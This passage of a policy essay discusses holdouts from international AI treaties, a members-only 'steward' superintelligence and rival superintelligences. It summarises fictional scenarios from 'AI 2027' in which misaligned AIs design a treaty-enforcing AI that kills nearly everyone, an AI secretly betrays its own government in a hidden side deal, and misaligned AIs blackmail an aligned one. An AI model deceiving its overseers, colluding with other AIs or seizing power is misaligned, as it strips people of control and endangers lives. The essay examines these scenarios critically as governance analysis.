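A holdout can also lead members to loosen a treaty's limits, even if they keep the treaty in force. In the 1920s and 1930s the main naval powers limited the size of their battleships by treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and it refused to join a new treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in 1936. The next year it secretly began building the *Yamato*, which was far heavier than the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. When Japan would not say what it was building, the three members raised their limit to 45,000 tons in 1938.

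A leading AI power would be the most likely holdout to make members leave, because they could not risk falling far behind it. The middle power might draw members away more slowly, by getting rich outside the charter and making membership look like a bad deal. Faster AI progress would make members more nervous in both cases, since a state that left a few months too late might never catch up.

Even supporters of AI agreements expect them to be fragile. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, AI 2040 gives its own proposed deal a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be a little over 6 per cent a year.

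Disputes among the members could drive some of them out. The critique of "AI 2040" argues that the plan has no real procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, the American and Chinese presidents yell at each other and bargain until both ban a new training method. The critique argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling matters by threats, so they would be reluctant to sign one that left them with only threats. One of the plan's authors replied that even such a loose deal would be much better than none, and that they would welcome proposals for a better procedure.

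A steward could supply the missing procedure by judging disputes itself. That is an advantage over an ordinary treaty, but a member that kept losing might still decide to leave, and it would be unclear what it could take with it. If it took a copy of the steward, there would be two stewards, possibly with different instructions. If it took nothing, its right to leave would not mean much, because it would be at the mercy of an AI it had helped pay for.

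The founders would need to settle this before they built anything. They could agree, for example, that the steward must protect a departing member as it would any other outsider, and that the remaining members must shut it down if too few of them are left. A members-only steward would be worth trying in more circumstances if people could safely dismantle it.

### A rival superintelligence

A leading AI power that stayed out of the treaty might build its own superintelligence, and several middle powers might manage it together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computers and researchers to build competitive frontier models within a few years, though they would probably need to invest much more to keep up. The blueprint is about helping such countries compete and doesn't discuss a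 steward, but its argument suggests that five middle powers outside a charter would be more dangerous to the charter together than separately.

The steward and its rival could fight or make a deal. Both sides would usually do better to avoid a war, but they might disagree about who would win, or have no way to make each other keep a promise. A side that was falling behind might also attack before its position got worse, which is the reasoning behind deterrence by sabotage. Fast progress would make such an attack more likely because a lead of a few months could be decisive, while strong defences would make it less likely because the weaker side could wait more safely.

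In both endings of *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, the American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a peace treaty. In the more hopeful ending, each country gradually replaces its AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. They do this at the same pace so that neither gains by stopping halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the machines running Consensus-1 in its own country.

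This is an ingenious answer to the problem of trust between governments, but it assumes that governments can trust the AIs that design the treaty. In the bleaker ending, both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the hopeful one, the American AI is aligned, but the public treaty conceals the real one, in which the Chinese AI betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, AI orchestrates a bloodless coup that overthrows the Chinese leadership, and other countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

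The story identifies a real weakness in any treaty that superintelligences negotiate, though it isn't evidence that they would bargain like this. Inspectors can count chips but may be unable to discover what the AIs have agreed between themselves. The endings also exclude almost every country from the bargain, as two powers create a governing AI and the rest of the world loses its influence. For the excluded countries, Consensus-1 is a steward that has no right to its power over them.

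A steward that cared about human life could also be open to blackmail by a rival that did not. In the AI Futures Project's later story about Agent-4, the aligned AI, Elara-3, is on the stronger side but accepts only a quarter of the resources in space, because its two misaligned rivals threaten a war that would kill enormous numbers of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the story, found the events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but added that similar things often happen in the group's simulation exercises. The treaty's members could reduce the danger by building strong defences in advance, but they could not make the steward indifferent to the threat without making it less safe for everyone.

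Whether a members-only steward would be worth creating against such a rival depends on what the leading power would do otherwise. If that power would hold back as long as everyone else did, building a steward would start the race that the charter was supposed to prevent, so the members should offer a mutual halt first. If it would build a superintelligence regardless, the members would have their strongest reason to build a steward, which could give them some protection and something to bargain with, but they would also have the least time to make sure the steward was safe.
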